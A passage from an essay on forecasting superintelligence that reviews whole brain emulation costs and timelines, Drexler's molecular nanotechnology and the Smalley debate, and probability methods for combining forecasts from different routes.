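1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one through a microscope. This destroys the brain.
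2. **Turning images into a model.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses (the connections to other neurons) and estimates how strong they are.
3. **Simulation.** A computer calculates how every neuron responds to its inputs, moment by moment, and connects the result to a simulated body.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, provided they knew what each part does locally. This depends on what the two called scale separation, which means that at some level of detail the behaviour of smaller parts averages out, as the behaviour of single atoms does in a laser. If the brain has no such level, emulating it is infeasible.

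### The 2008 roadmap

Nobody knew which level that was, so the roadmap estimated the computing needed at each one. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected it to be the second, third or fourth row of the table. The roadmap gives dates for a budget of $1 million, using two trends in the price of computing. The last column shows the slower trend's dates with the roadmap's adjustment for a $1 billion project.

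| What the model includes | Operations per second | $1 million, fast trend | $1 million, slow trend | $1 billion, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 | 2004 |
| Each neuron's firing and connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2023 |
| Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2049 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2068 |
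| States of protein complexes as well | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 | 2081 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 | 2182 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the level of detail in the third row is sufficient, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. These are the earliest dates at which the computing would be affordable, and they don't take into account when the scan would be ready.

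The slow trend has been more accurate. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 67 trillion of the relevant operations per second and costs around $30,000, so $1 million buys roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is close to the slow trend's projection for 2023 and hundreds of times less than the fast trend's projection for 2019.

Estimates of the computing required have fallen, though. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay that draws on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, starts from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a fairly detailed model, about 700 times less than the figure in the roadmap's third row. After allowing for shortcuts, it estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly because of the memory required. AI companies already run larger clusters, so computing is probably no longer the main obstacle.

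Raw computing power can also give a misleading impression of progress. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the model did not reproduce any person's actual connections.

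### From a fly to a cubic millimetre of human brain

Scientists finished the first complete wiring map of a nervous system, or connectome, in 1986, after tracing the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by hand. The first map of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* is a newer map that covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, about 166,000 neurons in total.

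Mammalian brains are much harder to map. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole brain, and contains 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. Its images took up 1.4 petabytes, and when the team released the map, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

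Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how long a whole mouse brain would take, and the result can be scaled up to a human one:

1. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, contains 5 × 10¹⁷ points.
2. One of the fastest electron microscopes images about 200 million points per second over a long run, so it would need about 80 years.
3. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times as much. One microscope would need about 190,000 years.

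A laboratory would need 19,000 of these microscopes to finish in ten years. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a few facilities in the world have several.

Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a mouse map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Scaled up in the same way, by a factor of 2,400, that comes to $17–51 trillion for a human brain. Schons now thinks a mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, which scales to $240 billion for a human brain.

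The estimate fell so far because of three recent advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue in a gel to about twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. Protein "barcodes" make neurons easier to tell apart by lighting them up in distinct colours. And AI now does much of the tracing and checking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an optimised scan of swollen tissue might cost only about $4 billion, but this estimate assumes faster microscopes that don't yet produce sharp enough images.

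The checking matters most because experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. Better AI could eliminate most of this work, but not the need to slice, stain and photograph the tissue.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Scientists still can't emulate the worm faithfully, forty years after mapping its neurons, and this is the best reason to doubt that a map is enough. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to study because it twists as it crawls, and that the best recordings capture only about half its neurons. These difficulties explain part of the delay, but they also confirm that researchers need to record a brain's activity as well as map its neurons.

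Electron microscope images show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. They don't show which receptors it has, so researchers have to guess how strongly one neuron affects another. They also show little of the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole brain regions behave. Swelling the tissue lets researchers label some molecules, but only about twenty kinds so far.

The most serious gap is in understanding how synapses change during learning. They strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days, but a map records them at only one moment. Making the map destroys the brain, so nobody can go back to see how the same synapses change.

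In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The wiring alone accounts for an impressive amount of behaviour. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. An emulated scientist with the same limitation could not remember the result of an experiment.

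According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation with fixed synapses would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. One with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after long-term use of a drug, with a recognisable character but altered emotions and learning. Nobody knows how many measurements of lab-grown neurons it would take to determine the rules, but a million might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

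*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* doubts that a brain can be copied without understanding it. Its approach is to work out what each kind of receptor does for the animal and how, which could mean answering thousands of questions. If that is necessary, the date depends on the progress of neuroscience as a whole, and Sandberg and Bostrom's shortcut would not work. A complete emulation of a fly, including its ability to learn, would be a good test of who is right.

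### Emulation dates

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He missed that deadline. In 2024 his Blue Brain Project released a model of 4.2 million neurons from a rat's cortex, about one for every 20,000 neurons in a human brain, with their wiring inferred by computer.

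Current forecasts are more cautious. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be built within the decade at a cost of a few hundred million dollars. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely "in the next few decades", which is compatible with Sandberg and Bostrom's mid-century date but much less precise.

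Scanning is the most expensive step, but more money can speed it up by buying more microscopes. The slowest step is probably learning how synapses change, because it requires discoveries that nobody can schedule. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

AI could speed up the development of brain emulation, but then emulation would not be the cause of a singularity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a human emulation unlikely before AGI. Even with superintelligent help, it expects the work to take about six months at best, and more likely over a year, because laboratories would still have to grow neurons, test the process on mice and scan the human brain.

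The first emulations would also need a lot of hardware. If each required 20,000 H100s, the essay's projected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 of them at normal human speed. By comparison, Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run 20 million expert-level AI researchers.

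## Molecular nanotechnology

Scanning a brain is slow partly because it takes thousands of large, expensive instruments. Molecular nanotechnology would replace them with tiny machines that could also build more machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued since 1981 that such machines are possible, and some forecasters expected them to be in wide use by now. Nobody has built them, and the field has no record of steady progress to extrapolate.

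### Chemistry by position

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and wait for random collisions to bring the right parts together. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot, so that bonds form only there. He pointed out that cells already contain molecular machinery. A ribosome, for instance, links amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. His path had three steps:

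1. Engineers design new proteins, which bacteria then produce.
2. The proteins assemble themselves into machines that can position other molecules. Like natural proteins, these machines work in water.
3. Those machines build a second generation from stiffer materials, which can work without water and at extreme temperatures.

The first step looked very hard in 1981, because chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that designing a protein is easier, because an engineer who wants a chain of 1,000 amino acids can choose from about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences and needs only a few that fold predictably. In a 1988 note, he cited a designed protein, alpha-4, that was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size.

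Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to a wide audience. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints its description of an "assembler", a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyor belts deliver groups of atoms, and the arm puts each group in place by following instructions on a tape. With the right tape, the assembler could build another assembler.

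*Nanosystems* (1992) is a technical book that includes calculations of friction, vibration and error rates. It proposes a robotic arm 100 nanometres long. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, the arm would contain about four million atoms and make one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations. Nobody has built the arm, so this error rate is calculated rather than measured.

Drexler also moved away from free-floating replicators. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The smallest machines join molecules into blocks, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on. If each stage combines a thousand pieces, the result is ten times as long, wide and high as its pieces, so ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car.

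In notes of a conversation with Drexler, Open Philanthropy (2015) distinguishes the abilities described in the two books, because critics of one sometimes confuse it with the other. The difference matters fairly little for forecasting a singularity, because a factory that can make another factory can also multiply exponentially, although its owners would have to supply it and choose to let it multiply.

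### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated that a complete replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to be safe. He assumed that it places a million atoms per second, about as fast as a quick enzyme processes molecules. The rest is arithmetic:

1,000,000,000 atoms / 1,000,000 per second = 1,000 seconds per copy

10 hours = 36,000 seconds = 36 rounds of copying

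2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

If only the first replicator made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. If every copy also made copies at the same rate, there would be 69 billion replicators by then, weighing slightly over a milligram in total if their atoms are mostly carbon. After another 30 doublings, about 18 hours from the start, they would weigh more than a tonne.

The calculation leaves out errors. The table assumes that a single misplaced atom ruins a copy and that ruined copies build nothing.

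| Chance of an error per atom | Copies that work | Working machines after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | nearly all | 69 billion |
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 99% | 57 billion |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 90% | 12 billion |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 37% | 79,000 |
| 1 in 10⁸ | 0.005% | 1 |

The first row uses the error rate calculated for the *Nanosystems* arm. The second uses the rate that Drexler's 1981 paper gives for DNA copying in some cells. The assumption is pessimistic, because engineers could reject faulty parts before assembly and design machines that tolerate some damage. Still, a tenfold change in accuracy can determine whether growth is explosive or almost zero.

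Energy and materials would run short too. Suppose placing each atom takes one electronvolt, a little over a quarter of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. Growing from half a tonne to a tonne in 1,000 seconds would then take half a tonne of purified chemicals and about 4 megawatts of power, enough for some 3,000 American homes. Ten doublings later, the machines would need a thousand times as much of both. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later Drexler design that floats in a special chemical bath and absorbs its fuel and materials from it. Growth in such a bath would be logistic, levelling off at a limit set by the supply.

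In 2017, researchers at New York University reported a system of DNA tiles that doubled the number of copies of a pattern in each cycle of heating and ultraviolet light. It produced more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. But the system depended on a supply of ready-made tiles, which it only had to put together.

The arithmetic also starts with a working replicator, but someone would have to design the first one and build it without another replicator. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, complained that "assembler" was a name for something nobody knew how to make. He compared the discussion to planning car production in a world without lathes or drill presses. Even a working assembler would not be very useful by itself. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* notes that earlier theoretical work had given only fragmentary answers to how people could use such small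 devices in practice.

### What it would contribute to a singularity

Drexler estimated in 1981 that a cube a tenth of a micrometre on each side could store or process one bit. A cubic centimetre would hold 10¹⁵ of these cubes, about as many as there are transistors in 12,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling them would be difficult. If each cube erased a bit a billion times per second, the cubic centimetre would give off about 3 kilowatts of heat even at the theoretical minimum energy per bit, and today's circuits use far more than the minimum.

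Molecular machines could also make brain emulation easier. Drexler suggested they could take frozen tissue apart layer by layer and record the position of each molecule, whereas today's microscopes show mainly shapes.

The third contribution is faster manufacturing. According to an article in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, nanofactories would reduce the doubling time of the world's productive capital to "mere days or less". That is faster than the doubling every week or two that Hanson calculated for a new growth mode. Nanofactories can't manufacture land, and they could double that quickly only if the supply of land, energy and raw materials kept up.

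None of this supplies intelligence, because even a cubic centimetre of processors needs a program. The Foresight article avoids this problem by assuming that machines will also do the design work, thousands of times faster than human engineers. Nanotechnology is therefore incomplete as a separate route to superhuman minds, but it would make a singularity faster or more dramatic once somebody had AI or brain emulations to run on the new hardware.

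### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that Drexler's tiny robots would never appear. The two men then argued in four letters, published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

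Smalley originally argued, in a passage Finney (2001) excerpted on a mailing list, that a machine placing one atom must also control all the atoms around it. It would need a finger for each, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into a space one nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because the atom would cling to the finger instead of detaching.

Drexler replied that his machines don't need fingers, because they would move whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place. He also proposed a way for a tool to release a reactive carbon group. The tool would push the group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twist 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds with the group, and pull away to break the other. This was a good answer to the argument about fingers, and Smalley then turned to what would replace them.

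Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and that a machine that works in water can't make a silicon crystal, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, as a liquid does, and chemical groups fixed near the reaction site would imitate the liquid's other effects.

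Smalley overstated the case that controlled synthesis needs water. Chemists carry out many reactions without it, and some natural proteins work outside watery surroundings. In a 2004 letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. But all the complex molecular machinery anyone has seen at work comes from living things, which are full of water, so Drexler's dry factories had no working precedent.

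In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but not the one you want, because the atoms have to move together along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of the directions they can move. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably this way. Drexler's calculations indicated that well-chosen reactions could run a million times per second, as reliably as switches in a computer.

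This is Smalley's best argument, and calculations alone can't settle it. A useful factory needs many different reactions, and the error table shows how reliable each has to be. But he went too far in treating Drexler's lack of a working plan as a sign that the idea can't work, rather than as a reason to expect a long wait. Drexler responded by quoting Smalley's own earlier remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

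### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

The US Congress asked the National Research Council to study whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. The resulting report, *A Matter of Size* (National Academy of Sciences, 2006), also considered Drexler's proposal, without endorsing or rejecting it. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems he proposed could perform, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. The committee found the proposal hard to judge because researchers had not demonstrated many of its key concepts.

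The committee compared Drexler's work with two other examples of visionary engineering. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his theory of space rockets in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. The other was the space elevator, which nobody has built. The committee recommended funding experiments that test the basic steps, because a computer model of a stable structure does not show how to make it.

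A year later, Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) tried to plan those steps. Drexler helped lead the project, which held workshops at three US national laboratories. It divides progress into three "horizons":

- **Horizon I** uses existing biological machinery, DNA frameworks and microscope tips to make sensors, medicines and the first artificial molecular builders.
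- **Horizon II** has artificial builders working in liquids, and systems of about a thousand components.
- **Horizon III** has factories working without liquids, and products such as laptops that do 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The roadmap gives no dates for its horizons, so it is more useful as a list of what was missing, including microscope tips with a known and repeatable atomic structure, tools that can sense whether they have picked up or released a molecule, and arms that can be positioned to within a tenth of a nanometre.

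### Dates for molecular manufacturing

Drexler has often avoided giving dates. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a 1991 book that he co-wrote, calls the timetable "unpredictable" and asks whether the technology will take ten, fifty or a hundred years. According to the biographical entry *Kim Eric Drexler*, Senator Al Gore asked him how far off the technology was when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves, but not how quickly a research programme would overcome a series of problems. He then said 15 years, his usual answer when people insisted.

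The table includes that answer and a prediction he made for *Wired* magazine, which Elon University has archived. Kurzweil's two dates come from *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) and *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003). Ralph Merkle, who worked on assembler designs, gave his date in the MIT Technology Review article *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*.

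| Forecast | Event | Date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986, as Moravec reported it | The developments in *Engines of Creation* | Within 50 years | Ten years left |
| Drexler, 1992 | Major, large-scale applications | 2007 "would not be surprising" | Has not happened |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecule-sized devices, and a million supercomputers in a pocket | Around 2015 | Has not happened |
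| Merkle, 1997 | Products of molecular manufacturing | Probably "a few decades" | Still possible |
| Kurzweil, April 2003 | Most technology is small enough to count as nanotechnology | By the 2020s | True of computer chips, not of most technology |
| Kurzweil, December 2003 | Molecular assembly helps to overcome poverty, pollution and disease | By the 2020s | Has not happened |
| The roadmap, 2007 | Moore's law requires atomic precision | By about 2022 | Chips improve without it |

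Drexler's prediction of pocket supercomputers is the easiest to check. The fastest supercomputer in mid-1993 did about 60 billion operations per second. An H100 GPU does about a thousand times as many, but it is too big and hot for a pocket.

The roadmap's date comes from extrapolating Moore's law, while Drexler's 2015 and Kurzweil's April forecast come from the trend towards smaller devices. Kurzweil told Congress that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. In leading chips, the distance from one transistor to the next fell from about 260 nanometres in 2003 to about 48 in 2023. That is a factor of 5.4 in two decades, roughly what Kurzweil's rate would produce in one. Even if the trend had held, it would have been weak evidence for assemblers, because chipmakers print patterns onto silicon rather than building chips molecule by molecule.

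Drexler's answer to Gore of 15 years and Merkle's forecast of a "few decades" were both judgements about research that had hardly begun. Drexler's 15 years passed without any large-scale applications. Merkle's forecast has not been proved wrong, partly because it is so vague.

### What laboratories can do in 2026

Researchers can now do parts of what Drexler described, each with a different kind of tool.

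The most direct way to position individual atoms is with a scanning probe, a microscope with a tip that narrows to a single atom. In 1989, IBM researchers used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, which took about 22 hours. At that speed, arranging a billion atoms would take more than 70,000 years. Laboratories have become much faster since then, but they still make only small structures for special purposes. In December 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms that its researchers had placed in a silicon crystal.

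IBM's xenon atoms were resting on a very cold surface, whereas Drexler's machines have to make and break strong bonds. In 2025, the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies came closer to this by attaching specially designed molecules to a flat surface and using them to pull individual hydrogen atoms off a silicon tip, repeatedly and at chosen positions. The molecules also produced an image of the tip, which helps with the roadmap's problem of knowing the tip's exact structure. This adds a reaction to Smalley's short list, but a factory would also have to add atoms, in many combinations.

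DNA is better for making larger structures. Researchers can fold a long strand into almost any shape about 100 nanometres across, containing roughly a million atoms. In 2018 a team at the Technical University of Munich built a 25-nanometre DNA arm on a small plate and used electric fields to move it between chosen positions within milliseconds. Drexler's arm would move roughly a thousand times faster, and it would have to be far stiffer to place single molecules. DNA parts also contain too many errors. Machines that synthesise DNA typically get about one letter wrong in every few hundred to a thousand, while the replicator in the table needs an error rate of about one in a billion or lower.

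Protein design has made the most progress. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported new enzymes whose actual structures matched the computer designs to within a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. Drexler was right that engineers could design proteins before anyone could reliably predict how natural ones fold, so the first step of his 1981 path has largely succeeded, after about 40 years. Nobody has yet taken the second step, which is to make a protein machine that builds whatever its instructions specify from a wide range of molecules.

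A convincing sign that the route had begun would be a programmable machine that builds a three-dimensional object from about 500 strongly bonded pieces, repeatedly and without human correction. With one error per thousand steps, about 60% of the objects would be perfect. The more important demonstration would be a machine that makes working parts for a better version of itself, because the exponential growth in Drexler's arithmetic depends on that ability. Forecasters could then record steps per hour and errors per step each year, which would give them their first trend in molecular manufacturing itself to extrapolate.

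## Combining the routes into one date

Molecular manufacturing has no trend of its own to extrapolate, but forecasters have derived at least one date from most of the other routes and methods. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Method and forecaster | Event | Date | Chief input | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population curve, von Foerster and colleagues | Population becomes infinite | 2021–2032 | Two thousand years of population estimates | Central date has passed; growth has slowed since the 1960s |
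| Output curve, Roodman | World output becomes infinite | 2047 (median) | World output since 10,000 BCE | Recent growth is far below the curve |
| Milestones, Korotayev | Pace of change peaks | 2027–2029 | Lists of major events | Not yet due |
| Hardware, Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Steady improvement of computers | Four years left |
| Price of computing, Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Calculations per dollar, plus time for software | Plausible, though computing is behind his curve |
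| Price of computing, Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | The same curve and a much higher threshold | Needs decades of further doublings |
| Survey, Grace and colleagues | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) | Researchers' judgement in 2023 | Newer forecasts are mostly earlier |
| Measured ability, Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Time horizons | Evidence since April points to an earlier date |
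| Research feedback, Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | Speed-up measured at Anthropic | Rests mostly on one company's data |
| Genetics, timetable in the section on that route | Selected children start research | 2046–2076 | Predictor strength, plus 20–25 years of growing up | Selection is on sale, with small gains |
| Brain implants, Kurzweil | People connect their brains to the cloud | 2030s | Expected progress in nanoscale devices | Implants restore speech at about half normal speed |
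| Brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation of a human | Before mid-century | Price of computing and level of detail | Nobody has faithfully emulated a worm |
| Nanotechnology, Merkle | Products of molecular manufacturing | "A few decades" after 1997 | Judgement | Laboratories can do separate parts of the job |

Averaging this column would be meaningless, because the dates refer to different events. Even forecasts about AI alone can differ this way. Mowshowitz distinguishes the year someone develops a system, the year it changes the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. A forecaster who wants a single date must first choose one event. The calculations below use superintelligence, whether it runs on chips or in enhanced brains. Few rows date that event directly, so most would need extra time added, such as the time an automated research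 team takes to build something far more capable.

### The earliest arrival

Superintelligence arrives when the fastest route gets there, so its date is the earliest of the routes' dates. That isn't necessarily the date of the route with the earliest median, because a slower route could get lucky. The calculation therefore needs a probability for each route. Let Fᵢ be the chance that route i has arrived by a given year. If the routes are independent, the chance that none has arrived is the product of their separate chances of failure, and

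P = 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

is the chance that at least one has.

Suppose that AI has a 60% chance of producing superintelligence by 2040, while genetics, brain implants and brain emulation have 5% each. These figures are invented. Then

P = 1 − 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.66

Together the three slow routes have a 14% chance of producing at least one success, but they add only 6 percentage points, because in most futures where one of them succeeds, AI has arrived by 2040 as well. The faster AI is, the less they add:

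| AI's chance by 2040 | All four routes | Added by the slow three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points |
| 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point |

Combining routes would shift the forecast date more if the routes had similar speeds. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of producing a singularity by 2050, there is a 75% chance that at least one will, so the combined median date is earlier than 2050.

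Slow routes also have more effect on whether superintelligence ever arrives than on when. If AI has a 90% chance of eventually producing it and the other routes have an independent 50% chance between them, including them cuts the chance that it never arrives from 10% to 5%. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the existence of many paths to superintelligence should make us more confident that it will be reached. A participant in *SRG 4*, an online reading group on the book, objected that there aren't really many paths and that they are not independent.

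### How the routes affect one another

The objection about independence is correct. AI that is useful to scientists but still short of AGI could speed up genetics, and *Biological superintelligence* proposes using it that way. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce expects "biohackers" to rewrite their own genes repeatedly, with each gain in intelligence helping them make the next, and he too relies on narrow AI to find the edits. But if AI continues to improve, it reaches superintelligence first, and the biological route does not make the date any earlier. For the biological route to get there first with AI's help, AI would have to become good enough to transform genetics and then stall for more than 20 years while the genetically enhanced children grew up. Nanotechnology has a similar problem if it needs AI to design its machines.

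Progress on the other routes can also bring AI sooner. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom argued that enhancing humans would speed up machine intelligence, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He also expected work on brain emulation to contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* shows these links as arrows, several of which end at AI. A forecaster should account for this help by raising AI's probability. For example, a laboratory that mapped half a brain and used what it learned to build a better AI would have brought AI's date forward, even if it never completed an emulation.

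Emulation could still come first. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, describes a second transition that would then follow, from emulations to AI. If the emulations ran fast enough to count as superintelligent, the date would depend only on the first transition, to emulations.

Some events would delay all the routes together. A major war could destroy chip factories and laboratories, and a deep recession would cut most research budgets. Regulation is usually more selective. America's ban on trials of edited embryos, for example, doesn't slow AI, but a general turn against risky technology could affect every route. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested a more fundamental shared obstacle. Problems may become so much more complex that human and machine intelligence reach the same limit, in which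 case switching to another route wouldn't help. Bengio thought this could also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than humans, are not superintelligent.

Nobody knows how strong these connections are, but P can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route or higher than the sum of all the chances. In the invented example, it must lie between 60% and 75%. Misjudging the connections therefore matters less than misjudging AI, whose chance could easily be 30% or 90% instead of 60%. Dependence is a serious problem for a forecaster who thinks no route is clearly ahead. With four routes at 25% each, the formula for independent routes gives 68%, but the true figure could be anything from 25% to 100%.

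### Counting the same evidence twice

A growth curve should not be a separate route in the formula, because world output already includes the effects of computers, medicine and every other technology, and would include those of a future superintelligence. If output followed Roodman's curve towards infinity, some technology would have to cause that growth, and the most likely candidates are already in the calculation. Vinge made a related point in his 2005 talk when he described the long improvement in hardware as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies.

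Suppose a forecaster gave the growth curve a 40% chance by 2040 and combined it with the others as if it were another independent route. The total would rise from 66% to 79%, even though the curve adds no new way for superintelligence to arrive. The curve is more useful as a check. If the separate routes imply that explosive growth is almost certain by 2040, the forecaster should be able to explain why output has not sped up yet.

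The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The price of computing, expert surveys, time horizons and research feedback are four ways to estimate the same arrival date. In August, for example, Lifland and colleagues proposed coding uplift and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to time horizons for dating the same milestone, an AI that replaces programmers. If one method gives an 80% chance by 2040, another gives 40%, and they deserve equal trust, it is sensible to average them, which gives 60%. Treating them as independent routes would give 88%.

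Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only if some forecasts are too high and others too low, but recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts and Todd himself did too. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Averaging the forecasts of experts and superforecasters would therefore still have underestimated progress, which is a reason to give the leaders' near-term forecasts more weight than sceptics usually do.

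### Bostrom's five paths

Bostrom compared five paths to superintelligence in 2014: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations of people. He considered AI the most plausible, as Brundage notes. Events since then support that ranking, because only AI's measured abilities have improved fast enough for serious forecasts to give dates in the 2020s.

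Bostrom's reasons have held up less well. He gave emulation some chance of being the quickest path because it seemed to need better instruments rather than new theories. He still expected AI to arrive first, since a partial emulation could be turned into neuromorphic AI. AI developers instead overtook emulation without scanning any brains. He came closer to what happened in The Conversation, where he suggested that massive hardware could to some extent replace deep mathematical insight, though his example was a program that imitates evolution.

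*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives "very roughly mid-century" as the book's estimate for emulation technology. Progress with flies and mice is compatible with that date but doesn't confirm it.

Bostrom thought genetic selection was clearly feasible but slow, and would produce only weak forms of superintelligence. He seems right that it would be slow, given how long selected children take to grow up. Nobody has tested how far repeated selection could go, so there is no evidence yet for or against his claim about weak superintelligence. He was more dismissive of brain–computer interfaces, and the trials so far support him.

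Bostrom expected networks and organisations mainly to help people solve problems faster, which would bring other technologies closer. An AI company whose researchers direct many AI assistants fits this description quite well. In *SRG 4*, one reader argued that the intelligence of a team of people with ever better AI tools has no upper limit. Another replied that in that case most of the superintelligence would come from the AI. METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration supports the second reader, although people still choose which ideas to test.

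Bostrom was much less definite about timing. He wrote that he had no strong opinion, cited a survey estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and favored wide uncertainty on either side of that date. Arrival in 2027 or 2080 would be consistent with that view, so events can test his ranking of the paths much sooner than his timing.

### Slowdowns, catastrophes and conditional dates

Bostrom's forecast was also conditional on science continuing to advance and no catastrophe intervening. Someone could agree with Vinge that the singularity is the most likely *non-catastrophic* scenario and still think a catastrophe more likely. A disaster caused by superintelligence would not prevent superintelligence from arriving, so it belongs in a separate calculation.

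Vinge also described a less dramatic way the singularity could fail to happen, in which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of computing adds the same small gain. In that case, he expected large software projects to fail and demand for hardware to fall behind Moore's law. Strong demand for chips in 2026 suggests that this is not happening.

A forecast that sets such outcomes aside looks earlier than one that includes them. If A is the chance of arrival by some year when nothing prevents it, and q is the chance that something does, the overall chance is

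(1 − q) × A

The next table applies this to another invented forecast.

| Year | If nothing prevents it | With a 20% chance of prevention | With a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| 2033 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 2035 | 60% | 48% | 36% |
| 2040 | 70% | 56% | 42% |
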